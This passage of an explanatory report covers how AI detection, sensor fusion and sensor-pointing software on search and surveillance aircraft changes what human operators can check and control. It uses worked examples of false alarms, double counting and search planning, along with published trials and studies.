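The low threshold produces about 20 false alarms because the software wrongly flags 1 percent of the 1,998 objects that are not boats. Only two real boats an hour can raise alerts, so false alarms outnumber real ones despite the low error rate. If the same software worked near a busy harbour, where 20 of the 2,000 objects were boats, 19 of about 39 alerts would be real. A crew that had learned to trust the alerts near the harbour could be surprised by how many were false out at sea.

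A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The software judges 99.0 percent of the 2,000 objects correctly at the low threshold and 99.88 percent at the high threshold. A program that never raised an alert would judge about 99.9 percent correctly but would never find a boat.

The threshold determines whether the software or the operator rejects doubtful objects. When it is low, the software passes doubtful objects to the operator, who spends time rejecting most of them. If the threshold is raised, the software rejects these objects itself, and the operator can find any boats among them only by searching the original picture.

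The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a search for two people who may not survive the night, it makes sense to accept 20 false alarms an hour to find more of the boats, as long as somebody has time to check the alerts. For a routine count of fishing boats, a higher threshold may be better. A designer can also use two thresholds, so that strong detections raise alerts while weaker ones appear as faint marks that the operator can check when less busy.

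Where the software runs also affects what the operator can check. Cowan, in *Drone AI and the benefits to mission autonomy*, reports that navies and coast guards have used ViDAR, an automatic camera search system, on ScanEagle drones. Mark Palmer, then acting head of its maker, Sentient Vision, described aircraft that process their video on board and send back only the results, which saves a lot of radio capacity. But if the aircraft sends no other video, nobody on the ground can look for what the software missed until the aircraft lands, and then only if it kept the recording.

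### Trials with soldiers

The US Army's "aided target recognition" software marks and labels possible objects of interest for a soldier to judge. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an exercise in California where soldiers tried the software on small drones. Normally, they would have watched the video feed themselves. In the exercise, according to the programme's lead, a drone took off, flew to the area, searched it and sent back the targets it had detected without further human input. Sergeant Brian Ward, a squad leader, liked that more targets could be detected, "especially if you can choose which one to nominate". The software therefore needed no approval to search and detect, but the soldier still chose the target. Lafontaine works for the Army research centre that runs the programme, so his article is better evidence of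 what the Army tried than of how well it worked.

ExecutiveGov reported in autumn 2026 that the same centre had since tested the software with an operational unit. The engineers used the soldiers' feedback to adapt the software to new drone missions. The Army trains it on pictures from many environments so that it can find hidden or camouflaged objects in poor conditions. The centre is also combining it with software that coordinates several drones, ahead of a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Grace Hummel, an engineer at the centre, said the work with soldiers helps show what makes rapid adaptation possible. The Army is evidently still working on the problem Shanahan described, that each new place or mission can differ from the training pictures.

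Neither account gives a hit rate or a false alarm rate. Defense Daily's *Media Gaggle With Sgt. Maj. Kellen Rowley* gives no figures either. It covers a July 2026 assessment of recognition software on a small aircraft that hunts other drones. Rowley thought the software was heading in the right direction but needed more work.

No armed force or coast guard appears to have published independent accuracy figures for detection and tracking on working flights in 2025 or 2026. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an older report that Maven's software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began. That figure does not separate misses from false alarms, so a crew could not use it to work out how many alerts would be real. The benchmark results are more detailed, but they come from edited sets of videos, mostly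 of streets, and are of little use for judging how well software would detect or track a small boat at night.

### A second look in Ukraine

Ukrainian reconnaissance crews use AI to help catch what tired operators miss, according to an October 2026 report by RBC-Ukraine. The information comes from TAF Industries, a Ukrainian maker of reconnaissance drones, and includes no accuracy figures. The company's project manager, identified only as Vladyslav, said experienced crews fly over the same area for months and look for changes since the previous flight, such as fresh vehicle tracks or new trenches. The software highlights shapes that resemble vehicles or camouflaged positions. Staff at command posts also watch the live video, and if the operator misses something, analysts can replay the recording and compare it with other intelligence.

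In this arrangement, the operator searches the whole picture and the software provides another chance to find an object. The software helps more when it and the operator miss different objects. If each missed 20 of 100 vehicles and their misses were unrelated, only about 4 vehicles would go undetected. If they missed the same 20, the software would add nothing.

The crews look for changes and the software looks for shapes, so their evidence only partly overlaps. An operator might notice new tracks leading into a wood where the software finds no vehicle, while the software might highlight a vehicle that a tired operator missed. But a camouflage net can hide a vehicle from both. At night, the crews rely entirely on thermal cameras, which may reveal a netted vehicle that both missed by day, if its engine is running.

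## What is left to the operator when AI fuses the sensors?

The trackers described so far mostly follow objects in the data from one sensor. In the search without AI, the operator of the patrol aircraft compared the radar, the camera and the AIS broadcasts by eye and memory. Sensor fusion software makes that comparison and shows the operator one estimate of what is present and where. *Evolution of the JDL Model* (Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) defines fusion as combining data to estimate the state of an entity. For a boat, that state might include its position, speed and type. The operator no longer has to work these out, but still has to judge whether the software combined the right data correctly.

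### From several reports to one position

The software first has to align all the data to a common time and map. It projects each ship's position forward from its last AIS message, as the operator did by hand, and uses the aircraft's position and heading to convert the radar's distances and angles into map positions.

The software needs the turret's angle to map an object from the camera picture, and small errors matter. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 1,000 metres, the boat is 10 kilometres away, and the turret reading is off by a tenth of a degree. A sideways error of that size moves the boat 17 metres on the map, while the same error in tilt moves it about 180 metres nearer or farther, because the camera views the water at a shallow angle.

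Next, the software decides which reports concern the same object. If the radar is typically wrong by 20 metres in distance and half a degree in direction, its sideways error at 10 kilometres is 87 metres. Once the camera's errors are added, a radar report and a camera report of the same boat will typically differ by about 90 metres sideways and 180 metres in distance. Reports 400 metres apart sideways almost certainly come from different objects. But if two boats lie 100 metres apart, the software may be unable to match each radar mark to the right boat in the picture by position alone, and it then needs other clues, such as speed or length.

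The software then combines the matched positions and gives more weight to the more precise one, as the Kalman filter does in tracking. If the two sensors have typical errors *a* and *b*, the combined error *e* is:

1/*e*² = 1/*a*² + 1/*b*²

| | Typical error sideways | Typical error in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | 87 m | 20 m |
| Camera | 17 m | 176 m |
| Combined | 17 m | 20 m |

The radar measures distance well and the camera measures direction well, so together they locate the boat much better than either does alone. The formula assumes that the two sensors' errors are unrelated and that both reports come from the same boat. If the software mistakenly matched the boat's radar mark to a buoy in the camera picture, it would still calculate errors of about 20 metres.

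### When one report counts twice

The last step is to combine evidence about what the object is. Crews often call an object that they have detected but not yet identified a contact. Suppose a contact has a 5 percent chance of being the missing boat before anyone examines it, which is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The radar then measures an echo of about the right size. An echo like this is five times as likely if the contact is the missing boat as it is if the contact is something else. A second report, of two warm shapes in the thermal picture, also favours the boat five to one. The software multiplies the odds by each of these ratios:

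1/19 × 5 × 5 = 25/19

chance = 25 / (25 + 19) = 57 percent

This is correct only if the reports are independent, which here means that for an object of a given identity, the first report does not make the second any more or less likely.

Now suppose the second report comes from a coast guard ship instead of the thermal camera. The ship reports a "possible small boat", but its crew got this from the aircraft's own radar. The message adds no new evidence, so only one of the fives should count:

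1/19 × 5 = 5/19

chance = 5 / (5 + 19) = 21 percent

Software that has no record of where the ship's report came from will still calculate 57 percent. Engineers call this error double counting. If another station repeats the report, the software will reach 125/144, or 87 percent, even though only one sensor has measured anything.

Reports can also partly overlap. Two programs that examine the same thermal image may make some different mistakes, but a warm patch of floating weed could fool both. If, given the first program's report, the second program's report is only twice as likely when the target is present as when it is absent, the chance that the target is present is 10/29, or 34 percent.

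A single confidence score hides all this. The operator would see 57 percent after two independent reports, one report that the software counted twice, or one report that favoured the boat 25 to one. The score also hides disagreement between sensors. If the radar favours the boat five to one and the camera favours something else five to one, the score returns to 5 percent, the same as for a contact that nobody has examined. Yet another look with the camera might quickly settle the conflict.

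To avoid double counting, the software needs a record of where each report came from, called its pedigree. *Decisions-to-Data using Level 5 information fusion* (Blasch, 2014) includes "source analysis for pedigree" in fusion across a whole organisation. The record has to travel with the report, because if the coast guard ship's system removes it, the aircraft's software cannot recognise its own radar mark when that mark comes back.

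### What the operator can still inspect

Designers can combine the sensors at different stages. *Survey of Context Information Fusion for Sensor Networks based Ubiquitous Systems* (2013) describes the Dasarathy model, which classifies fusion by whether its inputs and outputs are data, features or decisions. A feature is a measured property, such as length or temperature. A finished track is a decision, because the software has already decided that an object is there.

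| What the software combines | In the boat search | What the operator can still inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Radar echoes and thermal pixels from the same patch of sea | The original pictures, if the system keeps them, but no separate conclusion from each sensor |
| Features | Length from the radar, warmth from the thermal camera | Each measurement, but not the details that the software ignored when it took them |
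| Finished tracks | A radar track, a camera track and an AIS track | Each sensor's conclusion and whether they agree, but no object that every sensor left out |

Fusing raw data can find objects that each sensor would miss alone. For example, a fibreglass hull's weak echo and faint warmth might each favour a boat by four to one. Software that checks each sensor separately, and reports an object only at ten to one, would miss the boat. If the software combined the data first, and the two signals were independent, the odds would multiply to 16 to one and the operator would get an alert.

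That alert would be hard to check, because neither picture would clearly show a boat. Separate tracks are easier to check, but they would have left this boat off the map. For a search, it makes sense to fuse raw data to find faint contacts, and to keep each sensor's picture so the operator can judge those contacts.

The operator can inspect those pictures during the flight only if the aircraft sends them. In September 2020, FlightGlobal reported the first flight of a Reaper with Agile Condor, a pod containing a computer that runs AI software. SRC Inc., a non-profit research company, had developed the pod for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The software was meant to detect, identify and track objects and to match data from different sensors. DefenseMirror listed these sensors as the day and thermal camera and a synthetic-aperture radar.

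SRC said the aircraft had limited storage and a radio link too slow for all the data. Under its plan, the aircraft would first search with the sensors best suited to large areas. When they found something, it would turn on a specialised sensor, such as a camera, and notify the operators. People would still decide what to do. In SRC's promotional video, the system used facial recognition to identify a man with a rocket launcher as an enemy fighter, and a commander could then send a convoy by a safer route. Neither outlet gave an error rate for the software.

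The US Army's small drones in the California exercise later worked similarly. An operator who receives only results has little to check them against, so one compromise is to send a small picture from each sensor with every alert.

### The JDL levels and "user refinement"

Writers on fusion often use the levels of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL) model, which a JDL group of US government representatives and other experts drew up in the late 1980s. *On the use of information fusion techniques to improve information quality* (2025) still calls it the de facto standard. The first five levels below follow the revised version that Steinberg and colleagues describe, with examples from the boat search.

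- Level 0 covers signals, such as separating radar echoes from noise.
- Level 1 covers single objects, such as the boat's position, speed and type.
- Level 2 covers relationships, such as how close the boat is to a shipping lane.
- Level 3 covers outcomes, such as where the boat will be at midnight.
- Level 4 covers the system itself, such as whether the radar and camera are aligned.
- Level 5, a later proposal called "user refinement", covers the operator's part in the process.

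A person or a machine could work at any of these levels, so they do not measure automation. Defense One's *Harnessing the full power of sensor fusion* (2009) described Level 3 as mainly human thinking with some help from software, but Steinberg and colleagues see no fundamental reason why machines cannot do such work.

Erik Blasch and colleagues proposed Level 5 because the earlier levels gave too little attention to human thinking. In the boat search, Level 5 would include telling the software which contact matters most, rejecting a wrong match or adding the harbour's description. In *DFIG level 5 (user refinement) issues supporting situational assessment reasoning*, Blasch (2005) described a split between those who pressed for more automation and those who argued for the role of the user. In a 2014 paper, he argued that completely automated systems were not achievable, so fusion needed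 user refinement.

Blasch also co-wrote the 2023 article, which treats Level 5 as part of managing the system instead of as another stage of estimation. The article warns that the numbering does not set a fixed order of work, and says of the original model, "We made it up." More naming schemes have appeared since. *Reclassifying Fusion*, an undated preprint, counts at least ten in use and notes that "Level 2" can mean assessing a situation, fusing features or fusing decisions.

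A buyer who asks for "Level 5 fusion" has not specified much. A list of what the operator must be able to change would be clearer. For example, if the operator can see that the software has wrongly matched a buoy to a boat's radar mark but cannot separate them, the wrong position stays on the map.

### What the operator adds

The operator can notice when the sensors are out of alignment. In the boat search, seven of the twelve radar marks belonged to ships broadcasting on AIS. If the radar positions shifted far enough, the software would stop matching them to the broadcasts, and the map would show those seven marks as unexplained and the seven ships as having no radar echo. If unexplained contacts suddenly increase, the operator has reason to suspect the system before searching for new boats.

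The operator may be able to identify the cause from the pattern of the errors. If the software has the aircraft's position wrong, all the radar marks shift by the same distance in the same direction. An error in the aircraft's heading shifts distant marks more than near ones, and an error of one degree moves a mark 20 kilometres away by about 350 metres. If the clocks disagree by 30 seconds, a ship travelling at 12 knots appears 185 metres ahead of or behind its true position. Software can also run these checks if its designers anticipated the fault.

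The operator can also settle conflicts between sensors. Suppose the radar shows the boat moving at 6 knots, but the thermal camera shows a cold engine. The software may treat one reading as an error or assign the readings to two different boats. An operator who knows that fishing crews tow broken-down boats home would look for another vessel just ahead.

Some information comes from people and doesn't appear in any sensor's data. A fisherman might tell the rescue centre that he saw a boat drifting near the contact. If his account doubled the starting odds to 2 to 19, two independent sensor reports would raise the chance to 50/69, or 72 percent. But if the coordinator had already used his account to set the starting odds, the operator would be counting it twice by doubling them, a mistake the software can also make.

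### Relating the map to the camera

To check a fused contact, the operator has to find it in the camera picture. This takes some mental effort because north is usually at the top of the map, while the direction at the top of the picture depends on where the camera is pointing. If the aircraft is north of a boat and the camera points south at it, south is at the top of the picture and east is on the left.

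*Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations* (Rabe and Hansman, 2016) reports four simulator experiments with 80 participants in total. In three of them, participants steered an aircraft around a target while keeping its camera on the target. They first had to find the target from a written description, such as a car approaching a crossroads from the west, and later reported the compass direction in which a figure moved away from it. They also squeezed a trigger whenever a light blinked, and slower responses indicated a higher workload. The other experiment tested only how people mentally rotate images.

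The most effective change was rotating the picture so north was always at the top. This cut the median time to judge a direction by about half a second, compared with 0.2 seconds for adding a north arrow. In the third experiment, every display already had the arrow, and aligning the views still cut wrong directions from 4.7 to 1.1 percent and wrong targets from 4.4 to 0.7 percent. In the fourth, which had 16 participants, wrong targets fell from 2.9 to 0.7 percent.

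Participants chose the right target less often when the camera picture, map and flight display were laid over one another. They also responded to the light about 0.04 seconds later, although the light's position may explain that delay. Putting all the patrol aircraft's sensors in one window may therefore not make them easier for the operator to combine.

Most participants in the third and fourth experiments had no experience with unmanned aircraft, and many were students. Each run lasted only about three minutes. Trained operators have more practice at relating the views, so they might gain less from the rotation. The results are useful for arranging a map and a camera picture, but they cannot show whether operators would notice a wrong match, because the software in these experiments did not fuse reports about an object.

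### When two views disagree

In their Swedish master's thesis, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested what people do when one view contradicts another. They showed 33 participants simulated videos of an unmanned ground vehicle carrying supplies. A drone flew about ten seconds ahead of the vehicle, and the drone's view appeared in a corner of the screen. In one of the two missions, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles, and participants chose whether to let it continue or to take over.

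The analysis compared stops where the vehicle's camera and the drone's earlier picture both showed a clear path with stops where the camera showed a clear path but the drone's picture showed a truck or logs blocking it. Participants took over in 42 of 132 cases (31.8 percent) when the views conflicted and in 10 of 132 (7.6 percent) when they agreed. On average, they rated the system's reliability 2.9 out of 7 when the views conflicted and 6.4 when they agreed. Even so, only three participants said they would prefer a system without the drone's picture, and many valued it for planning ahead.

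The conflict did not significantly increase decision times, but a fault in the videos makes this result hard to interpret. In most of them, a still picture from the drone appeared several seconds before participants had to choose, so they could make up their minds before the timing started.

Several participants were unsure when the drone had taken that picture, and two thought the drone was following the vehicle. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference between the views and the system's confidence level. They also suggest giving operators concrete data, such as the distance between the drone and the vehicle, instead of only a calculated arrival time. They based these recommendations on their results and earlier research, but did not test whether the changes improved decisions.

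The operator of the patrol aircraft could face a similar conflict between a new radar sweep and an older thermal picture. But the 31.8 percent figure may not apply to trained crews. The participants never had to drive the vehicle after taking over, and a wrong choice had no consequences. The newer view was also always right when the two views conflicted, whereas a new radar sweep at sea may miss a boat that is still there.

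Participants could at least see that the two views disagreed. If software had merged them into a single message that the path was probably clear, participants would have seen no conflict to investigate.

### What the display has to show

To check a fused contact, the operator needs to see which sensors contributed, how old their reports are, whether the reports conflict and which sensors are missing. For a contact with a score of 57 percent, the display might show the following.

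| Source | Report | Age | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Echo fits an eight-metre boat | 20 seconds | 5 to 1 for the boat |
| Thermal camera | Two warm shapes | 4 minutes | 5 to 1 for the boat |
| Day camera | Too dark for a usable picture | No report | None |
| AIS receiver | Working, but no broadcast from this position | 10 seconds | Almost none, as many small boats have no set |
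| Coast guard ship | "Possible small boat", copied from this aircraft's radar | 2 minutes | None, as it repeats the radar report |

The ages of the readings matter because a boat drifting at half a metre per second moves 120 metres in four minutes. The operator might therefore check whether the warm shapes and the new radar echo still belong to the same boat. The missing sensors matter because a blank AIS row could mean that the boat is not transmitting or that the receiver has failed. The display should also show whether the camera has scanned the area and found nothing or has not scanned it yet.

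With five rows for each of twelve contacts, the operator would have 60 rows to read and a camera picture to watch. Jonathan Atwood, a former US Army officer who now runs a company, argues in Shephard Media's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* that systems must simplify their data to reduce the "cognitive burden".

The display could keep one simple mark for each contact and open the table when the operator selects it. The mark would still have to change when reports conflict, become old or come from only one sensor. Otherwise, the contact would look certain and the operator would have little reason to open the table.

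## Who decides where the sensors look?

Sensor direction, which engineers also call sensor management, means deciding which sensor looks where, when and in which mode. The map on the patrol aircraft may show twelve contacts, but the camera can look at only one of them at a time. While it examines a buoy, it can't watch a boat drifting elsewhere. After each look, the operator or the software has to choose again with slightly different information.

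### Scanning and cueing

The simplest method is a fixed scan pattern, in which the camera steps through the search box row by row. The box in the boat search holds about 700 wide frames. If the camera moved to a new frame every five seconds, and every frame were within range, one pass would take 58 minutes. The operator can easily tell which water the camera has covered and when it will return. But the camera spends as long on water that the boat almost certainly never reached as on the most likely stretch. A boat drifting at half a metre per second moves 1,750 metres during the pass, so it can drift from an unscanned row into one the camera has already finished.

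A cue is a report from one sensor or program that directs another sensor or a person where to look, which reduces the number of looks needed. If the radar cues the camera, the camera has to look at twelve places instead of 700. The precision of the cue limits how far the camera can zoom in. At 10 kilometres, the radar and turret errors from the fusion example combine to give a typical sideways error of about 89 metres. A picture 200 metres wide, centred on the radar mark, would include the boat about three times in four. A picture 400 metres wide would include it 98 percent of the time, but the hull would be only 38 pixels long.

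It therefore makes sense to start with a wide view and zoom in. US Marine Corps Reaper crews do this by hand, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps to receive new smart sensor system for MQ-9 Reaper drones* (2025). They find the target, then get progressively closer until they can identify it, which Lieutenant Colonel Eric Duchene called a "three-ball collect". Duchene wanted software to take over these steps.

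A camera that only follows cues will never look at a fibreglass hull that the radar has missed. Combining cueing with a scan is one remedy. L3Harris, which makes camera turrets, sells them with a program called Automated Sensor Operator (ASO). L3Harris' *From Payload to Platform* (2026) describes how ASO scans a wide area and revisits every detection at full zoom "without interrupting the search pattern". With a single camera, thirty ten-second visits an hour would still use five minutes of that hour.

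### Choosing the next look

Planning software gives each possible look a value and picks the highest. In a search, the value can be the chance that the look finds the boat:

value = chance that the boat is there × chance that a look finds it, if it is there

Suppose the boat is in one of three areas. It is most likely in area A, but the swell there often hides a low hull. Area B is calmer, and a headland shelters area C.

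| Area | Chance the boat is there | Chance a look finds it, if there | Value of first look | Chance after an empty look at B | Value of second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The best place to look first is B, although the boat is more likely to be in A. A look at B misses the boat one time in five, so the chance that the boat is in B and the camera misses it is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the camera finds nothing in B, the figures for A and C are still 0.5 and 0.2, so the three add up to 0.76. Dividing each by 0.76 gives the new chances, and A becomes the best place to look. If the camera finds nothing there either, C comes next.

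Choosing the most valuable look each time is the best plan here if every look takes the same amount of time, the boat stays in its area, and repeated looks at one area succeed or fail independently. Looking at B and then A has a 0.44 chance of finding the boat, compared with 0.32 for two looks at A.

Real searches often don't meet those conditions. If a look at B takes six minutes, including the flight there, and a look at A takes four, then A offers 0.05 per minute and B 0.04, so the aircraft should start with A. Repeated looks may not be independent either, because a hull that sits too low in the water to be seen on the first look may also be too low on the second.

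Software can also rate a look by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the boat's location. Engineers measure this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With the three starting chances, the uncertainty is 1.49 bits. If the camera never raises a false alarm, a look at A leaves 1.25 bits on average, a look at B leaves 0.91 and a look at C leaves 0.90. This software would therefore choose C first, narrowly ahead of B, because a look there almost settles whether the boat is in C.

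In a search for two people adrift at nightfall, the chance of finding them is the better measure. The information measure suits tasks such as identifying unexplained marks, where ruling something out is also progress. By choosing between these measures before take-off, the engineer helps decide where the sensors will look.

### When the first look seems wrong

An operator who knows that the boat is probably in A may see the camera turn to B and conclude that the software has made a mistake. The operator's estimate of where the boat is may be good, but it doesn't account for how often the camera would miss the boat when looking at A.

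The software can also be wrong. The swell in A may have dropped since the software estimated a 0.4 chance of seeing the boat there. If that chance is now above 0.48, A is the better place to look first. A helpful explanation would include this threshold. For example, the display could show "B first, because swell in A would probably hide the boat. A is better if the chance of seeing the boat there is above 48 percent." The operator can then compare the software's assumption with the waves in the camera picture.

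*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) examines what people want to know about software that searches alongside them. In a simple simulation, 60 participants each flew one aircraft and could direct a second one flown by software. The software could set its own search priorities, follow the participant's or go to a point the participant chose. In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the software planned its path and chose targets, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most participants found its two formulas for setting priorities too complex to use during the simulation.

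One of those formulas made the software favour a quarter of the map only if it held at least seven more unknown targets than any other quarter. A participant who didn't know this might wonder why the software didn't favour a quarter with six more. On the patrol aircraft, a short reason for each look would probably be more useful than the full calculation. The participants came from a university and had all played video games, so trained crews might want more detail. Explanations can also have side effects. Participants who read a six-page description of the software adopted good strategies soonest, but also avoided risks they needed to take for a high score.

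The operator also needs to know what the software will do next. *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)* (Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues, 2015) describes work for the US Air Force on two kinds of display. One shows on the map what the machine perceives and decides, and the other shows its current activity in a diagram of possible states. On the patrol aircraft, the second display might show that the camera is checking mark 4 and will then resume the scan at row 12.

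### Ways to share the pointing

An operator who points the camera by hand can react to anything in the picture, such as a patch of oil or a floating lifejacket. But the search slows down whenever the operator has to talk to the coordinator or study the radar.

The operator can instead set areas and priorities and let the software decide where to point the sensors. Overwatch Imaging's ASO 12.0, released in July 2026, lets operators attach search areas and objectives to shapes on a map before the flight, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Overwatch Imaging Releases ASO 12.0 Software Update* (2026). The software then points the sensors, collects the images and produces the results.

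Priorities can contradict each other. An operator might tell the software to search all of area A without a break and also to check the probable boat every two minutes. If searching A takes five minutes, the software cannot do both. Hughes and colleagues describe a tool for catching such problems in missions with several aircraft. The operator writes conditions in English, the tool translates them into formal logic, and a program checks whether the plan meets them. The first version was for aircraft escorting a convoy. This kind of check can detect contradictions but not a poor choice of search area.

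The operator can also call a named routine, such as "check the unexplained marks". The operator decides when to start it, and the software carries out steps that the crew already knows. L3Harris offers a routine that turns the camera between several points of interest and describes the result as "simultaneous awareness", but the camera views only one point at a time. With four points, ten seconds at each and two seconds to turn between them, each point goes unwatched for 38 seconds out of every 48. A boat travelling at 6 knots covers about 117 metres in that time, enough to move from the centre of a picture 200 metres wide to outside it.

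The software can also do all the camera pointing while the operator watches and can interrupt, as in the veto arrangement. An undated abstract on Inknowvation, a site that lists research awards, proposes letting operators switch between such arrangements. Operators would delegate sensor tasks at several levels, see the automation's reasoning and redirect its "attention" in real time. The abstract reports no results.

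Changing between these arrangements in mid-flight saves effort only if the operator can do it quickly and always knows which one is active.

### Software between the crew and the camera

Overwatch Imaging, a company in Oregon, launched its ASO software for video cameras in 2024, as Unmanned Systems Technology's *AI-Driven Automation Software for Full Motion Video Gimbals* (2024) reported. The company's founder, Greg Davis, said in June 2026 that the software connects to an aircraft through a small computer between the sensor and the operator's workstation. The computer uses the same kind of connection as the crew. "From that position we can take command of the sensor," he told Burgess (2026), in *Overwatch Imaging's ASO Software Integrates AI with Sensors*. The software then searches and alerts the crew when it finds something.

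Davis said ASO requires no changes to the aircraft's mission computer and is compatible with sensors on the US Navy's Seahawk helicopters and Poseidon patrol aircraft. That would make it much easier to add ASO to existing aircraft, including crewed ones. The company planned to extend ASO to synthetic-aperture radar next.

The published evidence comes from companies that sell the system. L3Harris quotes an unnamed operator who found that ASO consistently detected vessels from 7 metres to more than 200 metres long. The company also reports reliable detection at ranges beyond 130 nautical miles (240 kilometres). The smallest vessels were about the size of the missing boat, but L3Harris does not say how far away they were or what the sea was like, so they may have been close by on a calm day. Without counts of missed boats and false alarms, a coast guard could not estimate how well ASO would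 search its own waters.

### When both command the camera

Suppose the operator turns the camera towards a flash on the water just as the software sends it to the next frame. If the turret follows the latest command, the camera may leave the flash half a second after reaching it. The operator turns it back, the software moves it on again, and neither completes a search.

For an ordinary camera move, the operator's command should override the software's commands and suspend them until the operator hands the camera back. The operator may have seen something the software missed, and a mistaken interruption wastes little time. ASO 12.0 offers "instantaneous manual takeover", a hotkey and simpler switching between automatic and manual control. Its announcement does not explain what happens to commands the software has already queued, or how control of the camera returns to the software.

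Returning control of the camera to the software can go wrong in two ways. If the operator forgets to do it, the camera keeps showing empty water while the scan stays paused. If the software resumes the scan after 20 seconds without input, it may pull the camera away from a boat that the operator is watching without touching the controls. A better design would show whether the operator or the software controls the camera, save the scan's position and prompt the operator before resuming.

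"Instantaneous" also depends on where the operator sits. A command sent through a satellite in geostationary orbit takes about a quarter of a second to reach the aircraft, and the picture takes as long to come back. The crew has to decide in advance whether the software should keep the sensors on a probable boat or continue the search if the link is lost. The crew should also be able to bypass any computer between them and the camera, in case it fails.

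### Places that nobody searched

An operator who points the camera by hand remembers at least roughly where it has been pointed. If software points the camera and shows only alerts, the operator cannot tell whether a stretch of sea without alerts is empty, hard to see into or still unsearched.

A map that marks areas only as "searched" can also mislead. Suppose the camera has looked once at each of A, B and C and found nothing. If the boat is in one of them, there is a 79 percent chance that it is in A, because the camera misses a boat there six times in ten. A crew that treats all three as finished would leave the most likely place. The map should therefore show the remaining chance that the boat is in each area and the time since the last look.

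The boat may also be somewhere the software never considered. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the drift estimate was wrong and the boat was outside all three areas. After the three empty looks, that chance rises to 23 percent. Software that allows only for A, B and C would keep dividing its looks among them. An operator who can see the limits of the search area might ask the coordinator for a new drift estimate.

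People leave gaps too. Davis told Burgess that the Navy sometimes doesn't collect data because it knows nobody can look at it. Software can search more of the data, and its record of the position and time of every frame is more reliable than an operator's memory. But the crew benefits from that record only if it appears on the map.

### Smart Sensor: software for several sensors and the flight

The aircraft has to be close enough for its camera to show useful detail, so choosing where to look also involves choosing where to fly. The US Department of Defense's Smart Sensor project aimed to let onboard AI direct both the sensors and the flight. In November 2020, the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center gave General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, a $93.3 million contract, according to AviationPros' *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020). Ball (2020), in *AI-Powered Sensing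 Technology to be Developed for MQ-9 UAS*, reported that the Reaper would carry sensors including a synthetic-aperture radar and a system for receiving radio signals. Operators would specify objectives, and the system would tell them when it found something useful.

The project first flew on a government-owned Reaper with Air Force test pilots in April and May 2022, during four weeks of tests at a range in the western United States. By then it belonged to the department's new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The project's software, called the "Brain", came from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which also interviewed crews about the tasks they wanted to keep. According to CDAO (2022), the Brain could control multiple sensors, interpret what they recorded and report its observations without analysts on the ground.

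Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the centre's former director, said the team completed "most of their technical objectives" and that the flights were not yet an operational test. CDAO did not list the objectives or publish detection rates. The tests therefore show that the system could fly on a Reaper, but not whether it aimed the sensors better than a human operator would have. Colonel Nicole Ruff-Lehman, who led the Air Force's Reaper programme office, said the aim was to let operators supervise the aircraft and take manual control when problems were complex.

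General Atomics later said Smart Sensor had worked successfully at sea during a 90-day deployment for the US Indo-Pacific Command in 2023. In April 2024, the company won another contract, worth $94.8 million and expected to be completed on 31 March 2026, according to Sensors and Systems' *GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract* (2024). DefenseScoop reported that the Marine Corps planned to add a "smart sensor system" to its Reapers in the last quarter of 2025, but Duchene did not say whether it came from the same project. No public announcement appears to confirm that the Marines received the system or to describe what followed the 2024 contract.

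### An analyst and an automated pilot

In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested what happens when one party needs a closer look and another flies the aircraft. In a simulated aircraft cabin, 28 participants each played an analyst who had to find armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. The aircraft had to bring every ship within sensor range, but it took damage if it entered an enemy ship's weapon range.

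One version of the automated pilot followed a fixed search pattern, and the analyst had to steer it around the danger by setting new points on the map. The other version avoided the weapon ranges by itself. It used a control barrier function, which limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary. If *h* is the distance to the boundary and *k* is a constant, a simple version of the rule is:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

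With *k* set to 0.05 per second, the aircraft may approach the boundary at up to 100 metres per second from 2 kilometres away, but at only 20 metres per second from 400 metres away. At the boundary, it may not move any closer. The automated pilot looked for the command closest to its planned one that obeyed the rule for every enemy ship.

This version reduced damage when there were many fast ships, but missions took longer. Results also varied less between participants. On a combined score for damage and time that ran from 0 to 1, the scores of the middle half of participants spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for the fixed pattern. But when weapon ranges overlapped, the automated pilot sometimes found no safe command. It then flew into the danger without warning, and participants who did not reroute the aircraft took damage.

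A few participants kept overriding the search pattern because they wanted to choose the route themselves. Some of the extra mission time also came from the aircraft's wide, slow turns. A patrol aircraft's sensor operator could have the same problem if software kept the aircraft out of closed airspace that offered the only good view of a contact. The display would need to show which views the route allows and how long each will take.

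With many ships, 70.3 percent of participants passed a question about the situation after using the fixed pattern, compared with 44.4 percent after using the version that avoided danger. The example questions differ, however. One was about how many red targets had appeared, and the other was about which quarter of the area had the fewest ships. The second may have been harder, so the lower pass rate may not reflect a loss of situation awareness.

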